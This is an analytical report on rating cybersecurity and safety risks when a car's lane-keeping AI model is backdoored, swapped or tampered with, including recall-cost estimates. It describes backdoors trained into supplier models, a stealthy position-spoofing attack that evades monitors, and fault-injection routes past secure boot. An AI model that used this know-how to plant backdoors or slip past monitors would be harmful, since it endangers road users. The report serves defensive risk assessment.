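| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the standard's examples, an attacker gets into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and sends a false command that switches off the headlamps at night, and the car hits a tree. Severe impact and medium feasibility give a risk value of 4. Marques and colleagues rated the same attack using the likelihood, severity and required skill listed in a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got 3. They suggest that their result may be more realistic, but they have no data on real attacks to support this. Many companies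 start reducing risks at a value of 3, so both results would probably lead to action here, but if the two methods gave 3 and 2, the choice of method might determine whether a company acts.

### A worked example

The table rates four ways a fleet of 500,000 cars could end up with the wrong lane-keeping model. All the values are illustrative, and a real team could justify different ones.

| | One car altered by hand | Backdoored supplier model | Insider release to the fleet | Accidental wrong build |
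|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A workshop technician writes altered weights to a customer's car | An intruder at the supplier trains a backdoor into the model | A release engineer swaps in an altered model just before signing | The release team sends out a model meant for another car |
| Cars affected | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Impact | Severe: possible head-on crash | Severe: same crash when the trigger appears | Severe: same crash | Severe: same crash |
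| Elapsed time | 17: months to defeat the start-up checks and work out the file format | 4: a published backdoor experiment took about 100 hours of computing | 4: a few weeks to prepare the model | No attacker |
| Expertise | 6: expert in hardware attacks | 6: expert in hiding backdoors from tests | 3: familiar with the release tools | No attacker |
| Knowledge | 0: can study a second-hand computer | 7: confidential training data and network design | 7: confidential release procedure | No attacker |
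| Window | 4: has the car for hours or days | 4: needs weeks of access to the training system | 1: has access every working day | No attacker |
| Equipment | 4: specialised fault-injection tools | 0: uses the supplier's computers | 0: uses a work computer | No attacker |
| Total and feasibility | 31, very low | 21, low | 15, medium | Does not apply |
| Risk value | 2 | 3 | 4 | None |

The insider's rating depends on how analysts interpret the knowledge factor. The release procedure is confidential, but the engineer already knows it. If analysts therefore give knowledge 0 points instead of 7, the total falls to 8, feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. Breier and Hou cite industry authors who found that this points method often gives inconsistent results, particularly because analysts disagree about the window of opportunity. They also cite a study of machine-learning models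 in automated driving that concluded that a single value can't express an attacker's effort.

The example also shows how a protection changes a rating. If every release needs two independent approvals, the insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The analysts might then increase the score for window of opportunity from 1 point to 10, which would bring the total up to 24 and the risk value down to 3. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) calls the rating expected with such protections in place "targeted attack feasibility". The document that introduces the term was still a draft in July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026).

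Analysts who distrust their feasibility ratings can leave them out. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the automotive method to energy storage systems, bases its treatment of all 37 threats on impact alone because feasibility depends on data from each site. This is cautious, but it can't help a carmaker decide what to fix first, because all three attacks in the table would rank equally.

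### Rating an accident under ISO 26262

The wrong build has no attacker, so points for expertise or equipment mean nothing. Manufacturers assess such faults under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. For each malfunction and driving situation, engineers rate three things:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often cars are in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
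- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver or others involved would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

The severity, exposure and controllability ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

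Suppose the wrong build suddenly steers towards the next lane on a fast road. A crash could kill someone (S3), and people often use lane keeping on such roads (E4). Even within openpilot's steering limits, the car could cross the line in under 0.9 seconds, while a driver might take 2.5 seconds to react (C3). The result is

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

If the wrong build only lets the car drift slowly and the driver is holding the wheel, C1 might be reasonable. The total would then be 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. These ratings are also illustrative.

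In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied ISO 26262 to a generic lane centering system for the US road-safety regulator. One hazard they identified is that the car steers too little and leaves its lane or the road while the system is on. A model meant for another car could cause this without any part breaking. They derived five safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements.

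An ASIL sets how carefully engineers should develop the lane-keeping system. It doesn't measure how likely a company is to release the wrong build, because exposure describes the driving situation. A company that often mixes up its files therefore gets the same level as one that never has. To estimate the risk of a mistake like Rivian's, the company would also need to know how often its release process fails and how often its checks catch the error.

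ISO 26262 is also a poor substitute for a TARA when there is an attacker. It normally gives a lower rating to a fault that is dangerous only in rare situations, because exposure to them is low, but an attacker with a backdoor can place the trigger on the bend where it will do the most harm. ISO/SAE 21434 bases its safety impact ratings on the ISO 26262 severity scale and rates attack feasibility instead of exposure.

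### One car and a whole fleet

All four cases in the worked example have a severe impact, although one affects a single car and the others affect 500,000. Suppose the wrong model causes a fatal crash once in 10 million km, and each car drives 15,000 km a year. The expected number of fatal crashes per year is

15,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0015 for one car, and

0.0015 × 500,000 = 750 for the fleet.

Analysts could describe the fleet case as a separate damage scenario in which hundreds of people die, but they could not rate it higher than "severe", which is already the top of the scale.

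A good argument for rating harm this way is that the rating is meant to determine what protection a car needs, and a passenger in the one altered car is in as much danger as a passenger in any of the 500,000. But a rating that leaves out 750 deaths is a bad guide to where a carmaker should spend its limited time and money first.

EVITA, an older method from a European research project, partly accounts for the number of cars affected. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, it scores fatal or life-threatening injuries 3 if they affect one vehicle and 4 if they affect several. It also raises the financial, operational and privacy scores when an attack affects several vehicles. The fleet cases would therefore score higher than the single car, but an attack on two cars would score the same as one on 500,000.

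Another method, DREAD, averages five scores, one of which is for the number of affected users. Raising that score from 1 to 4 adds only 0.6 to the average. Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, used DREAD to rate 42 threats. An insider threat in manufacturing scored 3.6, "machine learning tampering" 2.4 and "decision AI model poisoning" 3.8. The tampering and poisoning threats sound closely related, yet tampering got 2 for affected users and poisoning got 4. Some of the averages are also wrong, so the ranking deserves little weight.

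Breier and Hou propose judging separately how far an attack's effects reach, which they call leverage. Leverage is extended if the attack yields something that many cars share, such as a key, or allows attacks on other cars without physical access. For a major or severe impact with extended leverage, the carmaker needs test results on production hardware before it may assume that the hardware resists the attack. If the effects stay within one unit, a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or an outside laboratory is enough, unless someone has already published a comparable attack.

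This solves only part of the problem. Leverage also counts as extended when an attack defeats secure boot, even in a single car, so a carmaker would need the same evidence for the technician's attack as for the theft of a fleet-wide key. The method covers hardware attacks and excludes manipulation in the supply chain, so it doesn't help with the backdoored supplier model. It also affects the evidence a carmaker needs but not the impact rating.

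A simpler remedy would be to report the number of exposed cars next to the risk value. Under the standard, a manufacturer can also add its own impact categories, such as the cost of a recall.

### What changes after a publication

The technician's attack in the worked example scores 31 points because someone has to invent it. Now suppose that a researcher publishes the method and somebody else shares an altered model that works. The next technician needs a week instead of months (1 point), and only has to be proficient (3). The window and equipment still score 4 each, so the total is

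1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12.

Feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk value rises from 2 to 5. Altering one car by hand now ranks above the insider's release to 500,000 cars, although the car's hardware hasn't changed.

Breier and Hou calculated the same effect for typical attacks on hardware without special protection. The table shows the total and feasibility for three of them. "Unlimited access" means the attacker owns the car or has bought a spare computer.

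| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a workshop | Follower who is a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage fault on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic fault on a start-up or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

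The electromagnetic attack gets all four ratings, depending on who attacks and what others have already published.

The standard's two simpler methods avoid this instability, but only by ignoring most of the evidence. One considers only the attacker's distance and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other multiplies four numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. For a physical attack, even the easiest combination gives

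8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91,

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. In an example gateway computer, both methods gave a risk value of 1 to an open debug port that exposed a secret shared by every car of the type. The points method gave 4. The TU Berlin attack on Tesla's computer also needed physical access, so under either simple method its publication would have changed nothing.

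Breier and Hou recommend rating every hardware attack from the start as if somebody had already published it, unless evidence shows that each new attacker would have to repeat the hard work. This is sensible because cars often stay in service for well over a decade. Under their method, the carmaker also watches for new publications and reopens earlier decisions when a publication affects a component it uses.

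The drawback is that many attacks will get a high rating until someone pays for tests. Breier and Hou checked their method against ten published attacks and found that, assuming at least major impact, it would have required evidence for all ten. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often the method would require unnecessary tests. They also haven't measured whether different analysts would reach the same ratings.

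### Attacks that monitors miss

A standard risk value also doesn't depend on whether the car would detect the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) tests how much this matters, using a simulated lane-keeping system. The attacker falsifies the message that reports the car's sideways position in its lane, without changing the software.

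A crude false position would contradict the car's other measurements, so a monitor could detect it. The stealthy attacker therefore records normal traffic on the car's internal network and fits a formula that predicts each position from earlier positions, steering commands and the car's rate of turn. During the attack, the car receives the predicted position plus an error that grows gradually to a small fixed size. The controller corrects for this error and steers the car out of its lane, while the reported position looks normal.

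The simulated car moved about 1.25 metres off its intended path, in a lane whose edge was 0.9 metres from the centre. It stayed outside the lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. None of the seven monitors, each set to give false alarms on 1% of normal samples, flagged more than 2.4% of samples during the attack. When ud din and Ahmed tried cruder attacks that also pushed the car out of its lane, such as replaying old messages or blocking new ones, the best monitor flagged between 66% and 100% of samples.

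An attacker who used confidential design data got almost the same result as one who used only recorded traffic. The attack using design data scores 21 points, so its feasibility is low and its risk value is 3. The attack using only recorded traffic scores 8 points, which raises the risk value to 5. A carmaker that assumed a stealthy attacker must know its designs would therefore underrate the threat.

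The four cruder attacks also got a risk value of 5, even though the monitors caught them. To separate them from the stealthy attack, ud din and Ahmed multiply part of the standard's risk formula by the share of samples that the best monitor misses:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × share missed.

For severe impact and high feasibility, the first two numbers multiply to 4. The best monitor missed 20.8% of samples in the replay attack and 97.6% in the stealthy one, so the results are

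1 + 4 × 0.208 ≈ 1.8 and 1 + 4 × 0.976 ≈ 4.9.

The idea is useful for wrong driving models. Monitoring would catch a plainly wrong model much sooner than a backdoored one, but the two get the same ordinary risk value if their impact and feasibility are the same.

However, the formula lowers the risk value too much when there is an alarm. In the replay attack, the simulated car still ended up 23 metres off its path because nothing in the experiment acted on the alarms. A lower risk value is justified only if the alarm leads to a response in time. The share of flagged samples is also a poor measure of detection, since a monitor that flags two-thirds of them has clearly detected the attack. A better measure would be whether the car can reach a safe state before it leaves the lane.

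The severe rating is uncertain too. It assumes an ordinary road speed, but the simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and drove at 20 km/h. The study shows convincingly that the risk formula ignores detection, but it gives much weaker evidence about how the attack would affect a normal car on a motorway.

### Paths that are missing from the diagram

The quality of a feasibility rating depends on the list of attack paths, which analysts usually draw up from architecture diagrams. Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving truck company PlusAI, argues in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* that this method misses the most dangerous paths in self-driving systems. Ma's hypothetical example is an internal connection that accepts messages from any program on the driving computer. An attacker who reached it could send false data to the planning software, but the diagram might show only an arrow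 between two boxes.

The same could happen with a lane-keeping model. A diagram might show the signed model file and the program that loads it, but leave out the compiled copy that the program saves at first launch. If the car doesn't check that copy, an attacker can change it without touching the signed file. The analysts would then rate the attack path through secure boot but miss this easier one.

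Ma recommends that security engineers read the code and try to attack the system before they finish the TARA. This is good advice, although the article is a company blog post and contains no measurements. The advice is hard to follow when a supplier keeps its code secret, and Ma admits that few engineers have all the necessary skills.

Song and colleagues partly address this by repeating the TARA during development, once the chips and software libraries are known, and adding attack paths from penetration tests and databases of known flaws. The carmaker also reviews each supplier's impact ratings in the context of the whole vehicle. In a virtual car, the rating for unintended acceleration by one control unit fell from severe to major because a central computer could detect and limit the acceleration. The rating for a missed software update rose from negligible to major.

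Such a reduction in the impact rating makes sense only if the backup works independently. If the central computer estimated the car's position in the lane with the same wrong model, it would not detect the error, and the impact should still be rated severe.

Automation can reduce the work needed for detailed analysis. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The user describes a component's hardware, software and connections and chooses a threat. One AI agent proposes attacks on each part, a second combines them into complete attack paths, and a third rates feasibility and impact.

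The team used the tool on components from four cars and confirmed 11 attack paths with penetration tests. Two of the cars had the same chain of computers between the entertainment system and the door controls, but one had an outdated encryption library and the other an exposed debug connection. Their risk values were 3 and 4, whereas an analysis based only on diagrams might have rated them the same. Human experts had treated the two cars too similarly and missed the debug connection.

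The third car is the most relevant to model substitution. Its computer calculated the hash of each update, which would have looked like a working protection on an architecture diagram, but it continued the installation even if the hash was wrong. The testers intercepted the connection between the car and the update server and installed altered firmware. DefenseWeaver had rated this attack as medium feasibility and highest impact, which gives a risk value of 4.

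DefenseWeaver needed less than half a minute per case, 98.8% less time than the experts. Seven reviewers scored its attack paths about twice as high as the experts' for novelty and 44% higher for how well they matched the actual system. The reviewers did not score the accuracy of the risk values, and the 11 confirmed paths don't show how many others the tool missed. It can also miss a connection that isn't listed in the description it receives. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current AI models would probably find more.

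Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the standard's second edition to start in 2026 and last at least three years. The plans include at least two worked examples and more guidance on how suppliers should carry out a TARA. None of the main changes listed concerns fleet size.

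## What would a recall cost, and how does that enter the assessment?

Recalling 200,000 cars with a wrong AI model might cost a carmaker about $5 million if it can repair all of them remotely, and about $209 million if it has to replace their driving computers. Both figures come from the worked example below, in which most of the unit costs are assumptions. A standard security rating may leave out these costs, because it measures harm to road users.

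### When a changed model becomes a recall

In the United States, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect or don't meet a federal safety standard. Under the federal statute, in *Title 49—Transportation*, a safety defect is any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The statute also treats the carmaker as the manufacturer of any equipment in the car when it was first sold. A carmaker therefore can't leave the recall to the supplier that delivered a backdoored model, although its contract may let it recover the cost.

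Guidance from NHTSA (2016) counts software, including the data used to operate computers, as vehicle equipment, so the guidance should cover a model's weights. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates how the regulator would approach a changed model. If nobody knows why a component fails, NHTSA looks at how often it fails and how that compares with similar components. If the cause is known, a defect can exist before anything has failed.

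This makes a substituted model easier to classify than a badly trained one. If a car is running another vehicle's model, engineers can find the cause by comparing two hashes. They may be unable to explain why a correctly installed network overlooks cyclists, and NHTSA would then have to rely on the number of failures.

The risk must also be unreasonable, which normally means that the defect is likely to lead to more than a negligible number of crashes or injuries. For a serious hazard, even a very small expected number is enough. A backdoor that steers a car off the road is serious, but a carmaker could argue that it will never cause harm because nobody else knows the trigger. The guidance doesn't settle that argument. NHTSA left detailed advice on cybersecurity for later but said that the law already applied to it.

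If a technician alters the model in one car, the altered weights affect only that car, but the weakness that let the technician in may be a defect in every car with the same computer. The guidance also counts failures from foreseeable abuse by owners, so a carmaker might still face a recall even if owners installed the altered models themselves.

### The Jeep recall as a precedent

The closest precedent is the 2015 recall of about 1.4 million vehicles that followed the remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee. Fiat Chrysler's American company told the regulator in a chronology that an outside tester had found the weakness in January 2014 (FCA US, 2015). A communications port in the car's radio, left open by mistake, accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. New cars received improvements from July 2014, but the company released no update for cars already on the road until 16 July 2015, about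 18 months after the tester found the weakness.

FCA US planned to offer this update through a service bulletin and letters to owners. On 21 July, NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead. The company agreed two days later, on the day its cellular provider blocked access to the port nationwide. Its committee nevertheless concluded that the weakness was not a defect, and FCA US's *Statement* (2015) told the public that "No defect has been found". But FCA's letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, said the company had decided that a safety defect existed.

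Because the company agreed to the recall, no court had to decide whether a security flaw that criminals haven't exploited is a defect. The case is therefore good evidence of what NHTSA will ask for, but weak evidence of what a court would order. According to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, NHTSA later reviewed 30 complaints and reports, 26 of them submitted after a magazine described the researchers' attack, and confirmed no cases of hacking.

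### Remote repairs are still recalls

A carmaker must file a recall notice even if it has already fixed the defect with an over-the-air update. NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla of this after the company sent out an update to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that NHTSA was already investigating crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. An improvement to a detector requires a recall only if it mitigates an unreasonable safety risk. The manufacturer must file the notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the defect.

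Tesla's 2026 recall of 218,868 cars shows how quickly a remote repair can work. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), one software version could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke. Tesla learned of the fault in an engineering car on 10 April and stopped the release that day. It began sending a correction on 11 April, decided on 27 April that a recall was necessary, and filed the notice on 4 May. By then more than 99.92% of the cars had the corrected software, so at most 175 still lacked it. Tesla knew of 29 warranty claims and field reports that might be related, and of no collisions.

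The fault violated a federal standard for rear visibility, so Tesla didn't have to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The report doesn't suggest that an AI model had changed. If a car had the wrong pedestrian detector, the carmaker might have to make that harder judgement.

The Jeep recall shows how much longer a repair can take without a remote update. Owners could download the update, wait for a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38% of vehicles as repaired in the first quarterly report and nearly 99% in July 2017, almost two years after the recall began.

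### A cost formula

The cost of a recall can be written as

cost = N × (r × c<sub>r</sub> + w × q × c<sub>w</sub> + n) + I + S + L + P.

The first part grows with the number of cars, N. A share r of the cars can be repaired remotely, at c<sub>r</sub> per car. A share w needs a workshop repair, at c<sub>w</sub> per car, but owners bring in only a fraction q of these. Notification costs n per car. The remaining terms are investigation (I), lost service (S), liability (L) and penalties (P).

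Regulators provide figures for only two of the unit values. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives an average completion rate of 62.1% for major manufacturers' recalls from 2018 to 2022, measured after five quarters of reporting. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates $1.53 for each letter to an owner, including printing, postage and obtaining addresses. NHTSA has no data on repair costs. Published cost estimates for recalling a tampered driving model are hard to find, if any exist.

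| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | 200,000 | Assumption |
| Remote repair | $2 per car | Assumption: data transfer and customer support |
| Workshop software repair | $100 per car | Half an hour's work, as in the Jeep letter; assumed $150 an hour and $25 for administration |
| New driving computer | $1,500 per car | Assumption: $1,200 for the computer and two hours' work |
| Workshop completion rate | 62.1% | NHTSA average |
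| Notification | $1.53 per letter | NHTSA estimate |
| Investigation, correction and retesting | $2 million | Assumption |
| Lost service | $10 per car repaired remotely; $100 for any other | Assumption: credit to owners for the time they can't use driver assistance |

### Three cases for 200,000 cars

In the first case, the carmaker repairs every car remotely. In the second, the wrong release has also damaged the update program in one car in five, so 40,000 cars must be repaired at a workshop.

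In the third case, an attacker has obtained a private signing key. The hash of the matching public key is fixed in the driving computer's chip, so an update can't make the computer reject what the attacker signs. The carmaker could release a repaired model, but the attacker could then sign another tampered one that the cars would accept. The example assumes that the chip has no spare key to switch to, so the carmaker has to replace the computers. If the public key were stored in rewritable memory, the carmaker could replace it with an update, which would cost less.

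For the second case, the workshop repairs cost

200,000 × 0.20 × 0.621 × $100 ≈ $2.5 million.

| | All remote | 20% workshop | New computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote repairs | $0.4 million | $0.3 million | None |
| Workshop repairs | None | $2.5 million | $186.3 million |
| Notification | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Investigation | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
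| Lost service | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $20.0 million |
| **Total before liability and penalties** | **$4.7 million** | **$10.7 million** | **$208.9 million** |
| Cars not repaired | None | 15,160 | 75,800 |
| Total if every car is repaired | $4.7 million | $12.2 million | $322.6 million |

Notification costs twice as much in the third case because the carmaker would probably have to send each owner two letters. US rules require it to notify owners within 60 days of its report, even if the new computers aren't ready, and to write again when they are.

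Sending the update accounts for less than a tenth of the cost in the first case. In the third case, the price of the computers affects the total more than all the other assumptions combined, and every extra $100 per car adds $12.4 million to it.

The formula gives a lower recall cost when fewer owners respond. In the third case, the low completion rate cuts the cost by $114 million but leaves 75,800 cars with a computer that an attacker can control. A carmaker should therefore budget for repairing every car and report the expected number of unrepaired cars separately. The 62.1% completion rate may be too high here, because NHTSA found that delays in providing a remedy appear to significantly affect completion rates. The Jeep recall, though, had a much higher completion rate than average.

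Penalties could exceed the cost of the repairs. *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (Department of Transportation, 2024) sets the maximum at $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. These amounts still apply because the government cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment (Federal Register, 2026). A carmaker would owe penalties for breaking the law, for example by reporting a defect late, but not for recalling its cars on time. The maximum would raise the cost of the all-remote recall from $4.7 million to $144 million. If each car counted as one violation, the penalty would reach its limit at about 5,000 cars and be no higher for 200,000.

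Liability is harder to estimate because it depends on who gets hurt. The recall statute leaves owners' other legal rights intact, and complying with a federal safety standard doesn't protect a carmaker from common-law claims.

### How detection time changes the cost

In the second case, the investigation costs a fixed $2 million and each affected car adds about $44, so the carmaker can save money by stopping a bad release early. Suppose an unstaged release reaches 20,000 cars a day. A staged release would reach only 2,000 cars in the first week, then 20,000 a day.

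| Fault found after | Cars affected, no staging | Cost | Cars affected, staged release | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20,000 | $2.9 million | 2,000 | $2.1 million |
| 5 days | 100,000 | $6.4 million | 2,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10 days | 200,000 | $10.7 million | 62,000 | $4.7 million |
| 20 days | 200,000 | $10.7 million | 200,000 | $10.7 million |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of staging, because a rare fault takes longer to appear when fewer cars have the release. An obvious fault can cost much less than any of these cases if the carmaker stops the release within hours, as Rivian did. Staging doesn't help with a stolen signing key, because every car that accepts the key is exposed from the start.

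A slow fix can also enlarge a recall, because the factory keeps building cars with the same weakness. The Jeep recall covered vehicles built between July 2012 and July 2015, and about half of that period came after the test that revealed the weakness. A complete fix in early 2014 would have kept many of the later cars out of the recall.

Good records also limit the number of cars recalled. Tesla could restrict its 2026 recall to cars that had run one software version. If a carmaker had 500,000 cars and couldn't tell which 200,000 of them trusted the stolen key, it might have to replace the computers in all of them. On the same assumptions, the cost would rise from $209 million to $519 million.

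### Recall cost as a separate business impact

A TARA rates financial damage by the losses to road users, not by what the carmaker would pay to recall every car with the same weakness.

A good reason to leave the carmaker's costs out of the assessment is that a passenger's protection shouldn't depend on the carmaker's finances. But a carmaker that considers only harm to road users will underestimate how much it could save by protecting a signing key. It can add recall cost as a separate impact category, though it is unclear how many carmakers do.

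Suppose a carmaker calls a cost below $1 million negligible, up to $10 million moderate, up to $100 million major, and anything higher severe. These limits are illustrative. If the wrong model could cause a fatal crash, the three cases would get these ratings:

| Case | Safety impact | Business impact |
|---|---|---|
| All remote | Severe | Moderate |
| 20% workshop | Severe | Major |
| New computers | Severe | Severe |

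The second case is just above the $10 million limit, and a slightly lower credit to owners would change its rating to moderate. The carmaker should therefore record the dollar amount as well as the rating.

The amount also helps in deciding whether a protection is worth buying. If better key protection costs $5 per car, or $1 million for the fleet, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the $208.9 million recall by at least

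1 / 208.9 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

over the life of the cars. This counts only the carmaker's money, so a protection that fails the test may still be necessary for safety.

### Why a cheap repair should not lower the safety rating

A carmaker that combines the safety and financial ratings can make a dangerous fault look less serious than it is. Suppose it scores severe as 4 and moderate as 2, then averages them. A wrong model that could kill someone (severe) but is cheap to repair (moderate) gets a 3, or "major". At medium feasibility, this lowers the risk value in the standard's example matrix from 4 to 3.

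The repair comes too late for anyone who is hurt before it arrives. Assume again that the wrong model causes one fatal crash in 10 million km and that each car drives 15,000 km a year. For 200,000 cars, the expected number of fatal crashes is

200,000 × 15,000 / (365 × 10,000,000) ≈ 0.82 per day.

If the carmaker needs five days to find and correct the fault, about four fatal crashes will have happened by then. Sending the update costs only $400,000. If we also assume a $10 million settlement for each crash, liability would add about $40 million, more than eight times the rest of the recall's cost.

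A remote repair may also fail because an intruder who controls the driving computer could block the update and report that the car had installed it. Tesla's completion rate of over 99.92% came from a recall for an ordinary software fault, when nobody was trying to prevent the repair.

When NHTSA monitors recall completion rates, it classes every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk, along with those that involve new technology or more than 150,000 light vehicles. Its 2016 guidance on unreasonable risk lists the likelihood, frequency and severity of a hazard among the factors the agency considers, but not the cost of the repair.

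A fast remote repair reduces the time cars spend driving with a wrong model. The carmaker can count this as a protection when it decides how to treat the risk, provided it has tested whether the update still works against an intruder, but the impact rating should stay the same.

A manager who faces a $209 million repair bill has a strong reason to conclude that a weakness isn't a safety defect. The people who decide should therefore settle the safety rating before they see the estimated cost.
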